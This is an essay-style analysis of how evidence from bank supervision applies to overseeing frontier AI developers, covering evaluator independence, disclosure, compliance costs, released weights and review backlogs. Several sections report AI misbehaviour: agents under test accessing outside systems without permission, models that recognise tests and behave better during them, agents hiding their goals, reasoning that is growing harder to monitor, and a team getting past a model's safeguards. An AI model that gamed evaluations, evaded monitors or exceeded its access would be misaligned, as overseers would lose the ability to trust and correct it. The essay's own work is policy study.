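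A bank has no reason to exaggerate the risk of its loans, but an AI company can gain by overstating what its models can do, because high scores in coding or mathematics attract customers. Curi notes that parts of the current testing system grew out of efforts to market new models. A developer would therefore tend to overstate a score that sells the product and understate one that triggers a costly safeguard.

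The AI evidence is also much thinner than the German evidence. It consists of a few judgements at one company, and METR twice agreed with that company that the overall risk was low. Loan defaults eventually showed that the banks had been too optimistic, but there is no comparable record for checking estimates of AI's danger. The finding probably carries over, but the size of the bias is unknown.

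### Could disclosure do the job instead?

Barth, Caprio and Levine preferred to rely less on officials and more on disclosure. Disclosure was associated with more credit but not reliably with fewer crises, so even in banking the case for it as protection against disaster is weak.

Readers of AI reports also have less information than a bank's creditors do. In the October assessment, Anthropic let METR state its overall conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

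Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily give the public more information. An October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, took place under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. Under the newer terms, METR saw far more but could publish a much smaller share of what it saw. The different subjects of the reviews may explain some of this, because the speed of a company's research is more useful to competitors than its arguments about misbehaving models.

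Anthropic gives another reason for secrecy, which is that some safety information could help malicious actors. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped plan a cyberattack might teach others how to cause harm. This concern rarely applies to bank disclosures, such as lists of bad loans.

Creditors also monitor banks because their own money is at stake, but a company that uses an AI model for accounting has little reason to stop using it over the risk that it could help someone attack a power station.

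Outside checks work best on products that anyone can use. Amazon's team found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, without needing access to Anthropic's files, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model this way. Incident reports could fill part of the gap, and Curi reports that OpenAI proposed a public reporting scheme in September after identifying six new incidents. But the scheme is voluntary, and Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Axios that relying on companies' goodwill is not enough.

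If companies simply published more, the disclosure would do less in AI than in banking. The public cannot check conclusions about unreleased models and relies on evaluators who have seen the evidence to vouch for them, so it matters a great deal whom those evaluators depend on.

### How independent are the evaluators?

American state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones, apparently because they had more to lose locally if a bank closed, and less because of corruption.

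SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges says an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Curi reports a similar concern about OpenAI. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

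METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for testing. Gyges thinks this access is worth millions of dollars and amounts to payment. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving had financed that programme. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the $10 million was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

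The table sets METR beside the other arrangements.

| Overseer | Who pays | Can the firm end the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free model use from AI companies | Yes |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, because no law requires it |
| Evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill | The AI company may pay, if payment doesn't depend on the results | Not without breaking the law |
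| US state bank examiners | Largely banks, through fees | Only by moving to another supervisor |

Anthropic's power to remove METR's staff matters more than the friendships. Gyges argues that the staff know Anthropic could send them away if they became difficult. METR's independence therefore depends partly on how embarrassing it would be for Anthropic to remove them.

Anthropic accepts much of the argument about money, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet it is paying Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should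 see or how they should report it.

There are two good replies to the critics. First, METR has published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including that the evidence in Anthropic's February report was inadequate. Second, few people can evaluate these models, and most of them know one another. Choosing evaluators for their lack of connections could mean that they miss weaknesses, as a small team did at Silicon Valley Bank, where specialists later found weaknesses in every area they covered.

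Karpf expects the pay gap between AI companies and evaluators to undermine evaluators' independence over time. He cites Anthropic's advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for such jobs. The banking research found little evidence that officials go easy on firms in the hope of a job, although its tests would miss individual cases. People also move from AI companies to evaluators, as an Anthropic employee recently did when he joined METR.

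A partial remedy would be for an independent body to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one. Countrywide, for example, moved to a more lenient bank supervisor.

Assigning evaluators to AI developers would work less well because there are so few evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a habit of leniency at METR would affect both companies. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models instead, which would remove friendships between reviewers and developers but give each reviewer a commercial reason to be harsh.

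The finding about independence likely carries over, though independence has a different effect in AI oversight. Evaluators can't yet order companies to do anything, so for now their independence affects what they look for and publish. It would matter more if a legislature gave them the power to stop training or releases, because companies would then have more to gain from influencing them.

### Costs, incumbents and access

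Small American banks spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance than large ones do, because much of the cost is the same at any size. Critics expect a similar pattern among AI companies and suspect that Anthropic wants it. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Washington Examiner) that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its share of an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

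A large fixed cost would hurt smaller AI companies more than larger ones. As a rough example, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate models, an average of at least $200 million a year. If a law required every developer to spend $200 million a year, the cost would be 40% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and 0.4% for one that takes in $50 billion. A legal requirement would probably cost less, because Anthropic's figure is a voluntary investment in a new field.

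Anthropic's June proposal avoids most of this burden by exempting small developers. Nearly every bank has to employ someone to handle compliance, but an AI start-up below the proposal's size limits would have no obligations under it. The part of the finding about small banks is therefore unlikely to carry over while such exemptions last.

However, exemptions can leave risky firms without close supervision. A higher size threshold let Silicon Valley Bank avoid closer supervision for years while it grew quickly. An exemption based on revenue could likewise miss a young AI company that trains a dangerous model before it earns much.

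The charge that strict rules protect incumbents is more convincing when applied to companies of similar size. Karpf argues that Amodei wants governments to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the rules would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. This suspicion about motive is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad, since a company that already tests its products well would gain from any law that made others do the same.

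Safety advocates have a nearly opposite complaint about the October draft: it requires too little of the leading companies. Both complaints could be right. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and a leading company could gain if light national rules that it already meets replaced stricter state ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. No law required this, and compliance costs played no part. Anthropic offered the model to chosen organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners, and reports that Anthropic also gave access to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

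The closest banking counterpart is de-risking. Like a large bank, an AI provider that cannot cheaply tell careful customers from dangerous ones is better off refusing most of them. With Mythos, most of the customers left out lacked a large company's reputation, and they also faced attackers who might soon have similar tools. Some still benefited indirectly, because partners could use the model to scan open-source code, which anyone may use.

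Anthropic loosened the restriction fairly quickly. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to around 200. In June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a related model with added safeguards, for general use. This arrangement resembles Ghana's tiered accounts, which offer most customers a limited service and those who pass stricter checks a fuller one.

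The main objection to comparing Anthropic's restrictions with bank account closures is that Anthropic was trying to keep a dangerous hacking tool from people who would misuse it, whereas a bank that closes a charity's account is usually trying to avoid a fine. Anthropic's restriction is easier to justify, but it still leaves out small firms. The finding that access narrows is therefore likely to carry over to the most dangerous models, even where small developers are exempt from the rules.

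Governments can narrow access further. After the June export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the US government's approval, according to notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small set of vetted organisations. A foreign hospital or bank that wants to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does may therefore need approval from both an American company and the US government.

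## Where does the banking evidence stop applying to AI?

Even the findings that probably carry over come from an industry that can survive a supervisor's mistake. When examiners miss a problem, the bank's capital absorbs the first losses, deposit insurance pays its customers, and the authorities follow an established procedure to close the bank. AI developers have no equivalent, and their models can do harm before anyone outside the company has seen them. Most of these differences strengthen the case for strict oversight of AI, but they also weaken the evidence that oversight modelled on banking would work, mainly because nobody has a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

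### Guarantees and capital

Bank supervision exists partly to offset the moral hazard created by deposit insurance, the factor most clearly linked to crises in the first cross-country study. AI developers have no insured depositors, so this reason for strict oversight does not apply to them.

Their owners can still leave losses to other people. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion could earn an extra $5 billion by skipping a safety review, and that skipping it adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The owners can lose no more than the company, so their expected loss is $4 billion and they gain $1 billion on average. The expected cost to everyone is $20 billion. A thinly capitalised bank has the same incentive to gamble, but most victims of an AI disaster would never have dealt with the company and so could not have charged it more for taking the risk.

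Capital requirements work in banking because a bank that lends $100 cannot lose more than $100 on the loan, so regulators can work out how much of that the owners should cover. Nobody knows the largest loss an AI model could cause, and money cannot undo some kinds of harm. Hirtle and colleagues could compare extra supervisory hours with extra percentage points of capital, but that comparison has no meaning for an AI company.

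Supervisors can also use a bank's capital to decide when to act. If it falls below the minimum, they have firm legal grounds to intervene, which an AI overseer lacks. Prevention therefore matters more in AI than in banking, but AI overseers have weaker grounds for it.

### Accounts and past failures

Danielsson points out in *The paradox of perfect supervision* that bank supervisors have limited information. But they work from balance sheets, and the accounts have to balance. A bank that overstates a loan must also overstate its equity or change some other figure, so an auditor can trace the error. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that an AI model's capability has no such accounting identity. A developer can report a better safety score without changing anything else.

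*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that AI's lack of an agreed risk measure is a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. Finance has value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare bad days. Nuclear power has core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core.

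That is sensible up to a point, since a rule needs something to measure. But it relies more on judgement, which is where American state and federal examiners differed most. The essay accepts that supervision makes capture more likely, because officials have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret. The Italian inspectors had an easier job because they and the banks at least agreed on what a non-performing loan was.

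Researchers can also study American bank failures going back to 1865, but whole-system crises are harder to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, call these crises "infrequent and unique". That description also fits the AI disasters people fear, none of which has happened yet.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers have released 100 powerful models without a disaster. If the true risk were 3% per release, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the record barely rules that risk out. At 3%, twenty releases a year would carry a 46% chance of at least one disaster. The record is also consistent with zero risk, and it covers only past models, which were less capable than the next ones will be.

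Banking also has procedures for failure. A supervisor can close a failing bank early, as strict examiners did after 2008, because the law sets out who takes over its deposits and loans. AI has no procedure for deciding who would secure a failed developer's models or keep them running for customers who depend on them. Mehta points out that the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy replaced earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports. However, a developer can switch off a model on its own computers much faster than an authority can wind up a bank. For example, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer within days.

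### Harm before release

An AI model can do damage while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house, whereas a loan cannot default before the bank makes it. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organisations' systems without permission. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught incidents of this kind, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model in internal use might also interfere with the training of its successor.

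Internal use is growing quickly. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, says that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo, which OpenAI has since engaged as an embedded assessor, so Apollo gains if others accept its argument. The argument still seems right, because a check at release cannot prevent harm that happens before release.

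Studies of how supervisors approve banks' risk models are of limited use here because they show how approval goes wrong when it happens at the right time, whereas a review at release comes too late to cover a company's internal use of an AI model. This weakens the case for relying on a strict release review alone and strengthens the case for overseers who are present all year. Mehta notes that the EU's AI Act puts some duties on developers before a model reaches the market, but that tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime.

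Some critics think the incidents don't require anything so new. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to treating the OpenAI case mainly as a failure of the model. They blame weak corporate oversight and think the debate is sidelining ordinary corporate liability, which courts already know how to apply.

They criticise a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, partly agrees with them. It says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that the more serious concern is training that leads agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

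If the critics are right, banking is a better guide to AI than it looks, because checking whether a company follows its own security procedures is ordinary work for bank examiners. Liability, though, pays out only after the harm, and only up to what the company is worth.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Developers sometimes publish weights, and thieves may steal them. In both cases, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that once weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

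Bank supervisors can usually correct a mistake. The European Central Bank reviewed risk models that supervisors had already approved and added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets. Regulators can't recall an AI model's weights once they have been released or stolen, so more caution is justified for AI than for banking.

Suppose three more months of testing would cost $1 billion in delayed benefits and have a 1% chance of revealing a flaw capable of causing $200 billion of harm. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and could stop it after 5% of that harm, releasing it now would cause $0.1 billion of harm on average, so the extra testing isn't worth it. If the developer publishes the weights and the full harm occurs, releasing now would cause $2 billion of harm on average, so the extra testing is worth it.

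The case for strict checks is therefore much stronger before anyone publishes the weights of a very capable model, but not much stronger for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The case for strict rules against theft of the weights is also much stronger. These conclusions rest on arithmetic of this kind rather than evidence about supervision, because no banking study covers a decision like publishing weights.

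### Examinations that take a whole product cycle

Michael Hsu, the former acting head of the OCC, wrote in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre that a bank examination can take a team of up to a dozen people 6 to 12 weeks. He thinks this rigid structure makes it hard to cut corners but is a hindrance when an industry changes fast. METR reviewed Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 12 weeks apart, so a 12-week examination of the first would have ended as the second came out.

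Models can change a great deal during a twelve-week examination. Hobbhahn reports that when asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speed-up doubled about every 2.7 months, slightly less than twelve weeks. This is only one coding task, and it is a bad guide to how quickly models become dangerous.

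Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a new version comes out every 12 weeks, starting in week 0, and one team needs 16 weeks to check each version. The fifth version comes out in week 48, but the team finishes checking it in week 80, when two newer versions are already out. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog of unresolved questions "review debt". Extra teams could clear it if there were enough qualified people to form them. Even with full access, OpenAI's own engineers took about two months to understand the significance of the first signs of trouble in 2026.

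The American evidence that yearly bank examinations work better than 18-month ones therefore does little to establish the right interval for AI. It does suggest that frequency matters, which supports keeping evaluators inside the companies, though it is unclear whether they could keep up. For banks, Hsu proposes automating routine checks, monitoring medium risks continuously and saving full examinations for the most serious risks. An AI overseer could adopt this approach more easily than a bank supervisor, because it would have no old procedures to replace.

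### Models that recognise a test

Banks tidy up for inspectors, as several did before the ECB's 2014 review, but a loan file stays the same while an inspector reads it. Some AI models, however, can recognise a test and behave better during it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported test-awareness rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in later experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed the awareness.

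Test scores can become more misleading as models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of tasks normally, but on only 1% when it recognises a test. Evaluators would measure 4.2%, close to the true rate, if it recognised a fifth of its tests, but 1.4% if it recognised nine in ten. Comparing those scores would make the model seem three times safer, even though its normal behaviour had not changed.

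The surprise inspections in Italy and Portugal worked partly because banks had no time to prepare, an advantage that is lost when a model can detect that it is being tested. German researchers could also compare predicted defaults with actual ones a few years later, but with a deceptive model the comparison might come only after the harm. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

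IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that evaluators currently lack the time and access for rigorous testing. It asks policymakers to make sure that models' written reasoning stays readable, since researchers have learned much of what they know about evaluation awareness from reading it. This remedy is already becoming somewhat less effective. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A rule that approves a model if it passes a fixed set of tests looks even less reliable in AI than it did in banking, where it was already not very reliable.

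### Rivals in other countries

A country that supervises its banks strictly keeps much of the benefit of their safety, even though banks also compete across borders. A country that regulates AI strictly could lose developers to a laxer country and still be harmed by the models built there. The UN panel warns that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. The method behind the cross-country banking studies would therefore fail for AI. If a disaster hits strict and lax countries alike, comparing their records shows no benefit from strictness, however much the strict countries reduced the risk.

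Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow only its own work, and that the same is true of countries. Companies also have a lot of money at stake in moving quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

International competition weakens the case for one country acting alone, but less in AI than in banking. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts only three to six US companies at the frontier, so American rules could cover a large share of the risk. With so few firms, close supervision would also be affordable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank groups, about three times as many as METR has inside Anthropic.

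China is the hard case for global coordination. Amodei wants democratic governments to attempt it while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of their missile sites, but missiles are easier to count than training runs.

### How bad it could get

Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet. That is far more than most bank failures cost, but well below the cost of a systemic banking crisis, which at 20% to 25% of a year's GDP would be roughly $6 trillion to $8 trillion in the United States. The argument that AI needs stricter rules than banks therefore depends on outcomes worse than the one he describes.

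Some people who work on AI expect worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. There is no historical record to check that estimate against. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

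The larger the possible disaster, the less strict oversight has to reduce its probability to be worthwhile. Suppose strict oversight cost $50 billion a year in delayed products and research. To be worth it, the oversight would have to cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by 10 percentage points, but the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by only 0.05 points. No study could detect so small a cut, since the banking researchers would usually have missed even a policy that halved the number of crises. Anyone who takes the largest harms seriously therefore has a strong reason to favor strict oversight, but can't expect statistical proof that it works.

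### Adapting the tools anyway

Mehta's July 2026 paper is the most developed attempt to adapt banking regulation to AI despite these gaps. It proposes safety "buffers" and early warnings for models that developers use internally. The table shows how it translates six parts of Basel III.

| Basel III | Mehta's version for AI | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models | No full equivalent |
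| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers | The EU's category of models with systemic risk |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls while capabilities are surging | Nothing |
| Public disclosure | Publication of computing use, test results and incident counts | Part of it, in EU law and company reports |
| Plans for winding up a bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model | Part of it, in company policies |
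| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit with machine-learning experts | Units in the UK, the US and the EU |

Three scores would set the size of a model's buffer. The first multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how many systems and people it can reach. The second adds up the hours that experts spent trying to break the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 500 hours from an independent team count as 500 if the team can see the model's internals, and as 100 if it can use only the public interface. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

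The first score can be far too low if a model's reach is underestimated. A model with 100 units of computing power and autonomy of 0.8 scores 4 if its reach is set at 0.05 because it runs in a sealed environment. If the seal fails and its real reach is 0.5, it should have scored 40. Mehta would set a minimum reach for highly capable models, but a low minimum corrects little, as Basel's 0.05% minimum for estimated default probability shows.

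The autonomy factor also compares each model with the most autonomous one in the industry. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous in the same year, the factor would not change, which is odd for a tool meant to detect risk building up across a sector.

The third score depends on a standing set of tests, so a model aware of testing would distort it more than the other scores. The word "buffer" is also a little misleading, because a bank's capital covers losses after something has gone wrong, whereas these buffers only reduce the chance of something going wrong. Mehta acknowledges that no central bank could step in if they failed.

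Mehta expects developers to game the scores, as banks gamed risk weights. To limit this, Mehta proposes standard tables for assigning scores, publication of the developer's own score beside the standard one, and outside audits. In Germany, banks could have understated their risk considerably without hitting Basel's later floor of 72.5%. The people who wrote that floor also had decades of data on loan defaults, and anyone writing an AI table would have no such record. Mehta concedes that the scheme might import "the appearance of rigour" and give false assurance, and plans trial exercises to test it, but reports no results.

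The early-warning half looks more promising because it does not depend on measuring danger precisely. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to expert groups with responses agreed in advance. The clearinghouse would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as a way around safeguards that works on two companies' models.

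Banking offers some support for both ideas. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found problems but didn't decide who should act, and Fed staff comparing several banks had provisionally spotted the weakness in the bank's stress test. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot because the two US agencies Mehta suggests for it have no power to demand reports. Mehta also warns that a hostile government could inherit the system and use it against companies it dislikes.

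### Stricter than banking, or too early for rules?

People draw opposite conclusions from these differences, and one is that AI needs stricter rules than banks have. Bank regulators have learned largely from crises, and they could do so because capital and insurance limited the damage. If an AI failure could be irreversible and very large, governments have to act before the first one. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, although he thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, went further, telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most important thing is to fully stop the development of truly superintelligent AI (proceedings on openparliament.ca).

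The other conclusion is that rules written now would rest on too little knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, calls outside assessment of these models relatively nascent. Wills warns that regulation can stifle innovation or fail to reduce the risk. A law that fixed today's tests in place could do both, by delaying useful products and letting through the models that are best at recognising when they are being tested. Early mistakes can also last. The crude risk categories of the 1988 Basel accord rewarded banks for making riskier loans, and Germany did not move to the next accord until 2007.

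In defense of early rules, an article in Lawfare argued soon after the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023, that dangerous capabilities were likely enough to justify targeted regulation despite the uncertainty. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense back then, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available. He thinks today's models are informative, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His argument holds only if researchers use the time well.

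The lack of knowledge is a good reason not to write detailed tests and thresholds into law, but it is a poor reason to stop officials from seeing inside the companies, since that is how they would learn what to write. These two conclusions conflict most over a power to stop training or a release. A supervisor who uses that power on judgement alone will sometimes be wrong, and without a common measure of danger nobody could tell when. Such mistakes are hard to identify even in banking, where every bank has accounts. It remains unclear whether all the banks that strict examiners closed after 2008 were beyond saving.
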